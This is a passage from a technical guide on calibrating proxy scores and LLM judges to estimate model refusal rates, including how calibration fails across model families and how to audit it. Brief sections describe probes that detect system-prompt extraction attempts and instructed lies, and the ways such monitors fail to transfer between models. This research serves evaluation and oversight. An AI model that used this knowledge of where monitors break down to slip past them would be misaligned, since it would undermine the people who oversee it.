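When only average rates matter, the evaluator can also use the opposite order, fitting the hierarchical model first and then an isotonic map from its out-of-fold predictions to the verdicts. The isotonic map corrects a poorly fitting logistic curve, but the hierarchical model's intervals for individual prompts no longer apply to the corrected rates.

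## Why a calibration can fail on another model family

A calibrator that predicts well on new prompts can still be wrong about D1, the invented model from a fourth family. The evaluator fitted it to scores and verdicts from six other models, and a score of −3 may correspond to a different refusal rate in D1. The overall level of refusal may differ, or the rate may rise more or less steeply with the score. The score can also measure something else in D1, for example if its refusals open with different words. The judge may also make different mistakes on D1's style of writing.

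### A different level or slope

Suppose refusals and non-refusals each have the same score distribution in D1 as in the earlier models, but D1's overall odds of refusal are three times as high. The odds of refusal are then three times as high at every score. Where the calibrator predicts 0.20, the odds are 0.25 for the earlier models and 0.75 for D1, so D1's actual refusal rate is 0.43. The AUROC is the same for D1 as for the earlier models because it depends only on the two score distributions.

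The calibrator's predictions reflect part of the change, since more refusals mean more high scores. With the score from the earlier calculation, which could reduce the Brier score from 0.160 to 0.120, the average prediction for D1 would rise from 0.20 to about 0.26, but the true average would be 0.43.

When the slope changes, the error depends on the score. The table compares tripling the odds with halving the slope while keeping a prediction of 0.20 unchanged.

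| Predicted rate | Actual rate, odds tripled | Actual rate, slope halved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.50 |

In both cases a higher score still means a higher refusal rate, but the halved slope lowers the AUROC because the rates at high and low scores are closer together. With the halved slope, errors at high and low scores also partly cancel, so D1's average may look right on one set of prompts and be far off on another with mostly high scores.

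Rates can differ greatly between models. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 141 protein-design prompts to 19 models, five times each, and had panels of language-model judges label the responses. Refusal rates ranged from under 1% to about 95% on identical prompts. The odds of refusal were 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others (95% interval 5.7 to 78, allowing for dependence within each model). Multiplying the odds by 21 would raise a rate of 0.20 to 0.84, and the ends of the interval would raise it to 0.59 and 0.95.

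Models from the same provider can refuse at very different rates. On 15 further prompts that any well-aligned model should refuse, GPT-5.5 refused all 75 times and GPT-5.4 Mini refused 8 times.

A calibrator could still work despite these figures, because a good proxy would give higher scores to the models that refuse more. Weidener and colleagues didn't test a proxy, but they found a kind of refusal that a score based on token probabilities would miss. On the 15 prompts, every refusal from Anthropic's models came from a content filter in the service around the model. The model's own probability of opening with "I can't" doesn't have to be high when a separate filter blocks the response.

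### Refusals that open with other words

Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, looked for the first tokens that best identify refusals in two small models. They put 3,668 questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security to Llama-3.1-8B ten times each and to Qwen3-8B eight times each. For Llama, the token "I" began 99.5% of refusals and 1.7% of other responses. For Qwen, they used two tokens, "I" and "As" (from "As a language model"), which together began 94.4% of refusals and 0.8% of other responses.

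A calibrator fitted to the probability of "I" will give many refusals low scores in a family that often opens refusals with "As". Suppose "I" separates refusals perfectly in the old families, but D1 opens a third of its refusals with "As", and these get the same scores as ordinary answers. The AUROC then falls from 1.00 to 0.83, and adjusting the calibrator's level or slope cannot restore it.

Choosing suitable tokens for each family doesn't make the scores equivalent either. By Epifantsev and colleagues' counts, Llama refused about 10% of the time and Qwen about 1.3%. A response that opens with the chosen token is therefore a refusal about 87% of the time for Llama but only 60% for Qwen, even though Qwen's non-refusals open with its tokens less often than Llama's do with its own. When refusals are this rare, a small share of ordinary answers opening with the token can make up many of the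 responses counted as refusals.

The labels probably make the tokens look like better signs of refusal than they are. Epifantsev and colleagues identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", so a refusal in unusual words could be labelled as an answer. The questions are also exam-like, and Llama's ordinary answers most often began with "The" or "To". "I" would be a much poorer sign of refusal in a model that opens friendly replies with "I'd be happy to help".

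Some models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Epifantsev and colleagues turned this off for Qwen3-8B. With it on, the first token would belong to the reasoning, and an evaluator would have to compute the score at the first token of the answer instead.

### A judge that errs differently

If the evaluator wants the rate that careful human readers would find, the calibration also depends on the judge's errors. Take the judge with sensitivity and specificity of 0.90. Suppose D1 wraps its helpful answers in warnings, and the judge's specificity falls to 0.80 on this style. At a true refusal rate of 0.20, the judge reports

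$$0.20 \times 0.90 + 0.80 \times 0.20 = 0.34$$

The evaluator, who still assumes a specificity of 0.90, applies the Rogan-Gladen correction and gets

$$\frac{0.34 + 0.90 - 1}{0.90 + 0.90 - 1} = 0.30$$

The corrected rate is one and a half times the true rate. If D1's true rate were 0.15, the same mistake would give a corrected rate of 0.26, and D1 would appear to refuse more often than a model whose rate was correctly estimated at 0.20.

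Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied this practice of estimating a judge's error rates on one model's responses and using them to correct another's. The experiments concern whether answers are correct and not whether they show a behaviour such as refusal, but the mathematics is the same for any yes-or-no verdict. In the notation used here, the bias in the new model's corrected rate is

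$$\text{bias} = \frac{\pi\,\Delta\text{sens} - (1-\pi)\,\Delta\text{spec}}{J_{\text{old}}}$$

where $\pi$ is the new model's true rate, $\Delta$ means the new model's value minus the old model's, and $J_{\text{old}}$ is Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) on the old model. In the worked case this gives $0.80 \times 0.10 / 0.80 = 0.10$. A fall of 0.10 in sensitivity instead would shift the estimate only from 0.20 to 0.175, because refusals are the minority. Dividing by $J_{\text{old}}$ makes every mismatch more harmful when the judge is poor.

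Fiedler proposes two checks before anyone shares a correction between models. $J$ should be well above zero for each model, and the difference in $J$ between them, $\Delta J$, should be small.

In Fiedler's simulations, one model's true accuracy was 0.05 higher than the other's. One set lowered $J$ while keeping $\Delta J$ at 0.05. The shared correction's confidence intervals missed the true gap too often even at moderate $J$, and more often as $J$ fell. The other set kept one model's $J$ at 0.3 and raised $\Delta J$. By $\Delta J = 0.3$, the shared correction had more bias and worse coverage than the raw verdicts. The raw verdicts were biased even at $\Delta J = 0$, because judging multiplies the true gap by $J$, here reducing it from 0.05 to 0.015.

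### A comparison with the wrong sign

Fiedler also compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. Fiedler used a third of the questions for calibration. The shared correction estimated each judge's error rates from Qwen's responses alone, as an evaluator might do when adding a second model after labelling responses from the first. In the table, each gap is Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's.

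| Subject | Judge | J on Gemma 3 | J on Qwen 2.5 | True gap | Gap from raw verdicts | Gap after shared correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Mistral Large | 0.397 | 0.516 | +0.003 | −0.046 | −0.089 |
| Maths | Gemma 4 31B | 0.642 | 0.671 | +0.003 | −0.038 | −0.057 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.094 | 0.382 | +0.048 | −0.127 | −0.330 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.181 | 0.528 | +0.048 | −0.115 | −0.218 |

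Gemma 3 was more accurate than Qwen in biology (0.766 against 0.718), but both judges' raw verdicts put Qwen ahead. The shared correction widened this false lead, and the 95% intervals for the corrected lead excluded zero. Mistral Large marked 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers as correct but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's, while its specificity differed much less (0.395 for Qwen and 0.348 for Gemma 3). From these values, the bias formula gives an error of −0.46 in Gemma 3's corrected accuracy.

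Estimating the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the result was too uncertain to use. With Mistral Large as judge, the estimated gap was −0.002, with an interval from −0.635 to 0.528. Fiedler had more success with prediction-powered estimation, which starts from the true labels on each model's own responses and uses the judge mainly to reduce noise. It recovered the right sign under both judges but overstated the gap, with estimates of 0.149 and 0.137.

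In biology, the 95% intervals for $\Delta J$ exclude zero, which is a clear warning against sharing a correction. In maths the intervals include zero, but the shared correction still falsely put Qwen ahead. Fiedler therefore treats an interval that includes zero as necessary but not sufficient for sharing a correction.

$\Delta J$ can also be near zero when the mismatch is large. If sensitivity rises by 0.10 and specificity falls by 0.10, $J$ stays the same, but the two changes add up in the bias formula. In the running example, a true refusal rate of 0.20 would be estimated as 0.325. Both changes occur when a judge becomes quicker to call a response a refusal, which is a likely result of a new writing style. Fiedler's engineering questions show the same pattern. Mistral Large had a specificity 0.159 lower on Gemma 3 than on Qwen and a sensitivity 0.055 higher, but the interval for $\Delta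 J$ included zero. The shared correction turned a true gap of 0.012 into an estimated gap of 0.208. An evaluator should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately, as well as $J$.

A comparison between two models can be correct even when both estimated rates are wrong. On law questions, Mistral Large's raw verdicts overstated both models' accuracy by about 0.39. Because the errors cancelled, the estimated gap of 0.025 almost matched the true gap of 0.026.

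Such differences may arise partly because judges overrate related models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overstate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same provider or family. It recommends calibrating each pair of model and judge on true labels. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) defines family bias as overconfidence in answers from the judge's own family, and proposes a correction for many groups of answers at once. In Fiedler's biology test, though, Gemma 4 31B understated the accuracy of the related Gemma 3 by 0.10 and overstated Qwen's by 0.06. Mistral Large, which is unrelated to either model, erred in the same directions, so the cause is probably how Gemma 3 writes its reasoning. An evaluator therefore can't determine which way to adjust just from knowing that the judge and a model are related.

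### How well rankings transfer

Most studies of transfer between families measure only the AUROC. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Model's Tell*, used a score much like a refusal-opening proxy. They appended a sentence such as "Based on the above, I will give my system prompt" to a conversation and recorded the probability of each token in that sentence. A small neural network turned these probabilities into a score for whether the user was trying to extract confidential text. On attacks and texts not used in training, the AUROC was at least 0.94 for each of 11 models. When they applied a network trained on one model to another model in the same family, the AUROC ranged from 0.87 to 0.97. Between families, the results varied more, depending on the pair.

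*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found a smaller difference for linear probes. The average AUROC was 0.849 for pairs of models in the same family and 0.808 for pairs from different families. On the hardest target, Qwen2.5-3B, probes from other models averaged 0.713, 0.167 below a probe trained on that model. The paper concludes that the particular source and target matter more than whether they belong to one family. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a method will work on another model because it is in the same family.

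*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) reports better transfer for probes that detect instructed lies. Activations from different models can't be compared directly, so Nyoma described each one by its similarity to the same model's activations on 48 neutral prompts. Probes transferred between three small models from different families with AUROCs from 0.87 to 0.98 and a mean of 0.933. The mean was 0.821 when the instructions for lying also changed.

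However, the prompts that asked for lies were longer than the honest ones. After Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the same length, the AUROC for transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 was still 0.87 to 0.90, but from Qwen to Phi-3 it fell from 0.96 to nearly 0. At that value, the probe ranked almost every honest answer above almost every lie. Phi-3 seems unusually sensitive to the padding, so it is unclear whether the original probe detected lying or prompt length.

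Cadile (2025), in *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action*, trained a separate empathy probe on each of three small models. Each probe had an AUROC of at least 0.996 on 30 held-out texts. All three probes scored the same 12 responses written by Phi-3. The correlation with human empathy ratings was 0.71 for Phi-3's probe, −0.06 for Qwen's and 0.18 for the probe from Dolphin, an uncensored version of Llama. Near-perfect AUROCs within each model evidently didn't guarantee that the probes would agree with each other. But with only 12 responses, the 95% interval around −0.06 runs from about −0.61 to 0.53, so this is weak evidence that Qwen's probe had no relation to the ratings.

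The favourable results also come from an easier problem than predicting refusals. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the same prompts count as attacks for every model, so a probe can succeed by recognising the prompt. That isn't enough to predict refusals, because one model may refuse a prompt that another answers.

### Why a transferred ranking is not a transferred rate

Nguyen (2026), in *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs*, tested ways of predicting whether three small models would answer MMLU-Pro questions correctly. One was a classifier that used only the question's text. Trained on Qwen's results, it reached an AUROC of 0.663 to 0.675 on Llama and Mistral, about as high as on Qwen (0.664), because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the others.

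This classifier gives a question the same score whichever model answers it, so it would predict nearly the same accuracy for all three models. Their actual accuracies were 43.7% for Qwen, 36.2% for Llama and 30.5% for Mistral. The ranking transferred almost perfectly, but a calibrator fitted to Qwen would have overstated Mistral's accuracy by about 13 percentage points.

Scores that depend on the model can have the same problem. Nguyen also used the average log-probability of the tokens in each answer, which had an AUROC of 0.714 for Qwen, 0.650 for Llama and 0.678 for Mistral. The AUROC is higher for Mistral than for Llama, but Mistral's accuracy is lower, so the AUROC does not indicate how accurate a model is.

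Preparing scores for transfer can remove the information needed to estimate a rate. Nyoma standardised the inputs to the lie probe separately for each model, so that each input had the same mean and spread in every model. This makes rankings easier to transfer. But if D1 has higher refusal scores than the other models because it refuses more often, standardising its scores would remove the difference the evaluator wants to measure.

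### Holding out a family and a set of prompts

To test transfer directly, the evaluator holds out some prompts and every model from one family. In the invented example, holding out family C and 40 of the 200 prompts divides the 12,000 verdicts as follows.

| | 160 training prompts | 40 held-out prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Families A and B | 6,400 verdicts, for fitting | 1,600 verdicts, test of new prompts |
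| Family C | 3,200 verdicts, test of a new family | 800 verdicts, test of both together |

The 800 verdicts match the intended use, in which D1 answers prompts that were not used to fit the calibrator. The other two test sets help explain a poor result. If the calibrator predicts well for families A and B on the held-out prompts but badly for C on the training prompts, the change of family is responsible. The evaluator repeats the procedure, holding out families A and B in turn, and can also rotate the held-out prompts.

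Leaving out only C1 would be too lenient a test, because C2 would still provide information about the family. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) shows how strict a test can be when the whole family is left out, though its families are groups of data sets, not models. Detectors trained on four data sets about compliance with rules had a mean AUROC of 0.552 on seven safety benchmarks. In the other direction, the mean was 0.476, slightly worse than guessing. Detectors trained on the target data scored between 0.78 and 0.98, so the targets weren't simply too hard.

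Holding out prompts also matters because a proxy may have learned to work on only one kind of prompt. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), probes for detecting lies had an average AUROC of 0.99 on the type of lie used in training and 0.67 on new types. Beyond about 560 training examples, more data improved results on the familiar type but worsened them on new types. An evaluator who tunes a probe on familiar data can therefore make it less accurate on new data without noticing.

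Like the held-out prompts, the held-out family must play no part in any earlier choice, including the choice of refusal openings.

For each held-out model, the evaluator computes the same measures as for new prompts. A wrong mean with a calibration slope near 1 and an unchanged AUROC suggests that the rate is higher or lower across all scores in that family. A slope far from 1 suggests that the rate rises more or less steeply with the score. If the AUROC drops sharply, reading the refusals with the lowest scores will often reveal an unfamiliar opening.

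These comparisons can't detect a change in the judge's errors, because both sides of each comparison rely on the judge's verdicts. In the worked case, the fall in specificity raises the judged rate from 0.26 to 0.34, but a model that refuses more could produce the same rise. Telling these two causes apart requires human labels on the new family's responses.

### Three families give three trials

With three families, the evaluator can run this test three times. If the predicted rate is within 0.05 of the judged rate each time, the success rate across all families could still be as low as 37% at 95% confidence, even if the three were a random sample. Rotating the held-out prompts through five folds gives 15 fits, but there are still only three families.

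A prediction range shows what this means for D1. Suppose the calibrator predicts 0.20 for a typical family, and families differ around their predictions with a standard deviation of 0.7 in log-odds. The log-odds of 0.20 are −1.39, so 95% of families have log-odds within

$$-1.39 \pm 1.96 \times 0.7$$

This corresponds to refusal rates from about 0.06 to 0.50. For about one family in eight, the actual odds would differ from the predicted odds by a factor of at least three.

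That range assumes that the evaluator knows the standard deviation. If 0.7 is itself an estimate from three families, the standard prediction interval for a fourth is much wider, because it has to allow for error in both the mean and the standard deviation:

$$-1.39 \pm 4.30 \times 0.7 \times \sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{3}}$$

The refusal rate could then be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.89. With ten families and the same estimated standard deviation, the range would be 0.05 to 0.57. An evaluator who wants to predict for new families should therefore spread the verdicts over as many families as possible, even if that means fewer models from each and fewer responses per prompt. But if families differ this much, adding more of them cannot narrow the range beyond 0.06 to 0.50, and narrowing it further requires verdicts on D1 itself.

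## Checking and refitting a calibration with few new labels

Before using the old calibrator on D1, the evaluator needs some verdicts on D1's own responses, because D1's scores alone can't show whether the same score still corresponds to the same refusal rate. Suppose D1 gets the same score on every prompt, and its refusal rate is either 0.25 or 0.75. The scores are identical in both cases, so any prediction of the refusal rate from the scores alone is off by at least 0.25 in one of the two. Afrin and Shihab (2026) use a similar example in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* to prove that no method can guarantee good calibration in a new setting from unlabelled data alone.

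### The audit sample

An *audit sample* is a small set of newly judged responses from the new setting. The evaluator proceeds as follows:

1. Fix a tolerance, the largest acceptable error in D1's average rate, say 0.05.
2. Draw prompts at random from the collection that the rate is meant to describe, leaving out any used to fit the calibrator.
3. Have D1 answer each prompt once and the judge mark each answer.
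4. Subtract the predicted rate from each verdict (1 for a refusal, 0 otherwise) and average these differences, called *residuals*.

A mean residual of 0.08 means that D1 refused eight percentage points more often than predicted. The standard error of this mean is the standard deviation of the residuals divided by the square root of the number of prompts. In the running example, the best use of the score gave a Brier score of 0.12, so the residuals have a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{0.12} \approx 0.35$. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) also uses the variance of the residuals to plan sample sizes.

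| Prompts, one response each | 95% margin | Chance of detecting a shift of 0.05 | Chance of detecting a shift of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.17 | 9% | 21% |
| 50 | 0.10 | 17% | 52% |
| 100 | 0.07 | 30% | 82% |
| 200 | 0.05 | 52% | 98% |
| 384 | 0.035 | 80% | over 99% |

The last row comes from the usual formula for 80% power at the 5% significance level:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.35^2}{0.05^2} \approx 384$$

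Labelling several responses to the same prompt is a poor use of labels here too. With 500 verdicts, ten responses to each of 50 prompts give a margin of 0.06, while one response to each of 500 prompts gives 0.03. These margins are misleading for rare behaviours, because an audit of 50 responses that finds no refusals is still compatible with a refusal rate of up to 6%.

### Why a passed audit is weak evidence

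With 50 prompts, a significance test will miss a shift of 0.05 in 83% of audits. A bad calibrator is more likely to pass when the judge labels fewer responses.

An *equivalence test* reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the average error is at least as large as the tolerance, and the evaluator accepts the calibrator only if the data contradict this. In practice, the evaluator computes a 90% interval for the mean residual and checks that all of it lies between −0.05 and 0.05. (The interval is 90% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level.)

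With 50 prompts, the 90% interval extends 0.08 to each side, so the calibrator fails even if the mean residual is zero. The interval can fit inside the tolerance only with at least 133 prompts. If the predictions are right on average, about 420 prompts give an 80% chance of passing. A tolerance of 0.10 reduces this to about 105.

Both tests check only the average. Afrin and Shihab give an example in which half the predictions are 0.25 and half are 0.75, but in the new setting the actual rates are 0.75 for the first half and 0.25 for the second. The mean residual is zero although every prediction is off by 0.5. Computing the mean residual separately for low and high scores would reveal the reversal, though the margin of error for each half would be about 1.4 times as wide as for the full sample.

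### Reuse, recalibrate or make no claim

Landesberg and Narayan base a decision rule on the audit. The evaluator reuses the calibrator if the mean residual doesn't differ significantly from zero. Otherwise, the evaluator either recalibrates with labels from the new model or makes no claim about the level of that model's rate. They recommend about 50 to 200 labels for each new combination of model, prompt and settings.

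In the main experiment, a calibrator fitted to GPT-5's quality scores for responses from Llama 3.3 70B was audited on four other configurations. It passed for the same model with a different random seed, the same model with a different system prompt, and the larger Llama 3.1 405B. It failed for a configuration designed to give poor, confusing answers, with a mean residual of −0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. Every model named in this experiment is a Llama, so the three passes are little evidence that the calibrator would work for another model family.

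The failure was also very easy to detect, since even 16 labels give a margin of error of only 0.17 when the standard deviation is 0.35. Their test of GPT-4o mini as a judge of its own solutions to programming problems is a more realistic case. In that test, the calibrated scores overstated success by 0.065. At the same standard deviation, an audit would need about 227 labels to detect this error with 80% power, more than they recommend.

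Their recommendation suits quality scores better than refusal verdicts. *From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) reanalysed 480 labelled responses from their public sample. GPT-5's scores had a standard deviation of 0.227 and a correlation of 0.390 with the cheap judge's scores, which implies a residual standard deviation of about 0.21. If the residual standard deviation were 0.35, the same precision would take 2.8 times as many labels.

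Landesberg and Narayan also lowered the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0125 because they ran four tests. This reduces false alarms but makes it easier for a biased calibrator to pass. An evaluator who adopts their rule should therefore use an equivalence test to decide whether to reuse a calibrator.

When the audit fails, Landesberg and Narayan may still report a ranking. Instead of levels, Sood proposes estimating win rates, meaning how often one model's response beats another's on the same prompt. The cheap judge picked a winner in 26 such comparisons and agreed with GPT-5 in 22. It agreed in all 18 comparisons that involved the deliberately poor configuration but in only four of the other eight, so these results are no evidence that it can rank similar models.

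### An audit across domains

Afrin and Shihab tested whether a calibration fitted in one domain carries over to another. Thirteen language models served as proxies by stating the probability that an answer was correct, and fixed rules or unit tests supplied most of the verdicts. The eight domains included mathematics, coding and summarization, and each had 24 items for fitting and 16 for the audit. Each transfer changed the domain but kept the model that wrote the answers, so the study did not test transfer between model families.

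They first tested whether a difference in accuracy between two domains predicts that a calibrator will fail to transfer. The correlation between the accuracy difference and the change in Brier score after Platt scaling was 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.55. On answers from a second model, the correlation was 0.09.

They also used the gap to compute a certificate, a lower bound on the calibration error in the new domain. With 16 audit items, the allowance for chance was so large that the certificate rejected none of the 2,688 calibrators tested. On simulated data with 1,024 labels, it detected only 13% of the calibrators whose error exceeded 0.10. The certificate is weak partly because it gives a worst-case guarantee that covers several calibrators at once. A simple test of the mean residual needs only about 96 labels to detect an average shift of 0.10 with 80% power, but it can't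 detect errors that cancel out in the average.

Refitting the calibrator on the 16 labels worked better. The table gives averages for the eight main proxies. The harm rate is the share of transfers in which calibration made the Brier score worse.

| Calibration | Brier score | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.414 | – |
| Platt, fitted on the old domain | 0.362 | 0.34 |
| Isotonic, fitted on the old domain | 0.336 | 0.33 |
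| Temperature, fitted on the old domain | 0.267 | 0.13 |
| Platt, fitted on 16 new labels | 0.278 | 0.12 |
| Temperature, fitted on 16 new labels | 0.243 | 0.09 |

The winning Brier score of 0.243 is hardly better than the 0.25 you would get by always predicting 0.5. Temperature scaling mainly made these small models less overconfident. The case for new labels is stronger for four somewhat larger proxies, whose Brier score started at 0.299. Platt scaling fitted on the old domain worsened that score by 0.018, while using 16 new labels improved it by 0.118.

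An evaluator with only 16 verdicts on D1 will therefore probably gain more from a simple refit than from a formal test. For a refusal rate, an intercept shift is a better choice than temperature scaling.

### Choosing a repair

The repair that needs the fewest labels shifts the intercept and leaves the slope alone. If $p$ is the old prediction, the new one is $\theta$ in

$$\log\frac{\theta}{1-\theta} = a + \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

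This corrects a change in level. If D1's odds of refusal are three times the predicted odds at every score, then $a = \log 3 \approx 1.10$ corrects every prediction. With 50 labels and a true rate of 0.43, the standard error of $a$ is about 0.33, so the 95% interval for the factor runs from about 1.6 to 5.8.

Darmon and colleagues correct a systematic bias even more simply, by subtracting the average error from every prediction. In this example, that raises every prediction by 0.17. The average on these prompts is then right, but a prediction of 0.02 becomes 0.19 when D1's actual rate is 0.06. On a set of prompts with mostly low scores, the corrected average would be much too high.

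If refusals rise with the score faster or slower in D1 than the old calibration predicts, the evaluator also has to refit the slope by multiplying the old log-odds by a coefficient $b$. In the running example, the standard error of $b$ is roughly 0.4 with 50 labels and 0.2 with 200, so an evaluator with 50 labels can easily miss that the slope has halved. In Afrin and Shihab's study, a fifth of the Platt fits on 24 items had a slope below 0.01 and so predicted almost the same probability for every answer. Oversampling high-scoring prompts improves the slope estimate, but the evaluator must then weight each residual by the inverse of its prompt's selection probability to estimate the average error.

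A hierarchical model can use D1's labels while keeping what the other families have in common. The evaluator adds the new verdicts and refits, and partial pooling pulls D1's effect towards the average. If families differ with a standard deviation of 0.7 in log-odds and the 50 labels alone give a shift of 1.10, the pooled estimate is about 0.90, which multiplies the odds by 2.5. If the standard deviation were 0.2, the estimate would be only 0.29 and the factor 1.3. With only three families, the evaluator should again try several values of the standard deviation.

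This update can correct a change in level, and also a change in slope if the model lets slopes vary. It is more stable than a separate refit when labels are scarce. If D1 answers some prompts that the other six models have already answered, the verdicts on those models' answers also help separate D1's tendency to refuse from the effect of the prompts.

If the shape of the relation changes, for example because D1's refusal rate levels off at high scores, the calibration needs a fresh fit to D1's verdicts alone. This takes about as many prompts as the original calibration, which used 160 in the running example.

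None of these repairs restores discrimination lost to unfamiliar refusal openings, and none corrects a judge that makes different mistakes on D1.

The evaluator has to test the repaired calibrator on new labels or by cross-validation, because a fitted intercept always makes the mean residual zero on the labels used to fit it.

### Prediction-powered estimation

If the evaluator wants only D1's average rate, there is no need to repair individual predictions. *Prediction-powered estimation* averages the predictions over many unjudged responses and adds the mean residual from the audit sample. With $N$ unjudged responses and $n$ judged ones, the estimate is

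$$\hat\pi = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j - f_j)$$

where $f$ is a prediction and $y$ a verdict. Suppose the evaluator computes D1's scores on 2,100 harmless prompts and the judge marks one response to each of a random 100. The average prediction is 0.20 for the other 2,000 prompts and 0.18 for the audit sample, where the judge finds 26 refusals. The estimated refusal rate is

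$$0.20 + (0.26 - 0.18) = 0.28$$

The audit sample alone gives 0.26, but by chance its prompts had slightly lower predictions than the rest, and the method corrects for that. If the predictions have a variance of 0.04 and are uncorrelated with their errors, the standard error is 0.039, compared with 0.044 for the audit sample alone. With the predictions, 100 labels give about the same precision as 125 labels without them.

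The estimate is unbiased even if the calibrator is badly wrong for D1, as long as the audit prompts are a random sample and were not used to fit the calibrator. If they were used, the evaluator can compute the residuals from out-of-fold predictions, as Landesberg and Narayan do.

The correction also adds noise. Darmon and colleagues prove that it increases the mean squared error when the proxy is already adequate. For example, if the old predictions for D1 were off by only 0.02 on average, a correction with a standard error of 0.04 would double the typical error. But an evaluator rarely knows that the bias is so small for a new family, and an interval without the correction would not account for that bias.

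If the predictions are unrelated to the verdicts, the corrected estimate is less precise than one from the audit sample alone. A refined version therefore weights the predictions according to their correlation with the verdicts, but the evaluator usually has to estimate this weight from the same few labels. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that, for normally distributed data, the refined estimate is always worse than one from the labels alone when the correlation is zero, and otherwise is better only above a minimum sample size.

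### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, derive how many labels a proxy can save. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the proxy's verdicts and the true ones, $n$ labels combined with unlimited proxy verdicts are worth at most

$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels on their own. For yes-or-no verdicts, they prove that no other unbiased estimator can do better without modelling individual prompts.

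They then consider a proxy that is wrong at least as often as the evaluated model. Its $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5, so it can at best double the effective number of labels. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and the proxy marks all ten mistakes as wrong, but also ten correct answers. Then $\rho^2$ is 0.44, and each label is worth 1.8 labels without the proxy.

The limit assumes random sampling and a proxy that agrees with the true verdict at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model answers correctly. If the proxy makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises to four. For proxies that give probabilities, Dorner and colleagues prove a weaker result that covers only prediction-powered estimation.

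On MMLU, the possible gain from yes-or-no verdicts stayed below two except when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using Llama 3.1 405B's answer probabilities instead also raised the gain slightly above two for Llama 3 70B, but not for models closer to the 405B model's level.

Recognising a refusal is often easier than answering a question, so a refusal proxy can exceed the factor of two. If 20% of responses are refusals and the proxy misclassifies 10% of all responses, it makes half as many errors as there are refusals, and the limit is four. But if only 0.05% of responses are refusals, even a proxy that is 99.9% accurate makes more errors than there are refusals, and the limit is two again.

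The refusal-opening score has a separate limit because it depends only on the prompt. If the intraclass correlation is 0.5, the score can explain at most half of the variance in single verdicts, which again gives a factor of two. The score in the running example explains a quarter of the variance, which gives a factor of 1.33.

Later studies report gains within the limit. In *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), a language-model judge was off by about 13 percentage points on R-Judge, a benchmark about the safety of AI agents. Three versions of the method corrected this and gave intervals 16% to 20% narrower than those from labels alone, equivalent to multiplying the effective sample size by about 1.4 to 1.6. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) found smaller gains outside model evaluation. For averages in a US health survey, a predictor trained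 on historical data increased the effective sample size by 12.2%, and the best language model by under 3%.

Choosing which responses to label could in principle reduce the number of labels needed further, since the limit assumes random sampling, but it can also be less efficient. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) reports that, on post-election survey data, labelling the cases where a model was most uncertain gave a smaller effective sample size than random selection.

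Landesberg and Narayan report a much larger saving. With GPT-5 labels for 5% of 5,000 prompts, shared across five configurations, they ranked 99% of pairs correctly at a fourteenth of the cost of labelling everything. This is consistent with the limit because they reused one configuration's labels for the others, and the 99% measures ranking accuracy, not the precision of each estimated level.

For a single estimate of D1's rate, reusing the old calibrator saves little labelling, because the labels needed to check it properly can be used to estimate the rate directly. An equivalence test with a tolerance of 0.05 needs about 420 labels, and prediction-powered estimation with the same labels gives D1's rate to within about 0.03. Reuse saves labels when one check serves many later estimates, for example if the evaluator measures D1's refusals every week with the same model, judge and kind of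 prompt.
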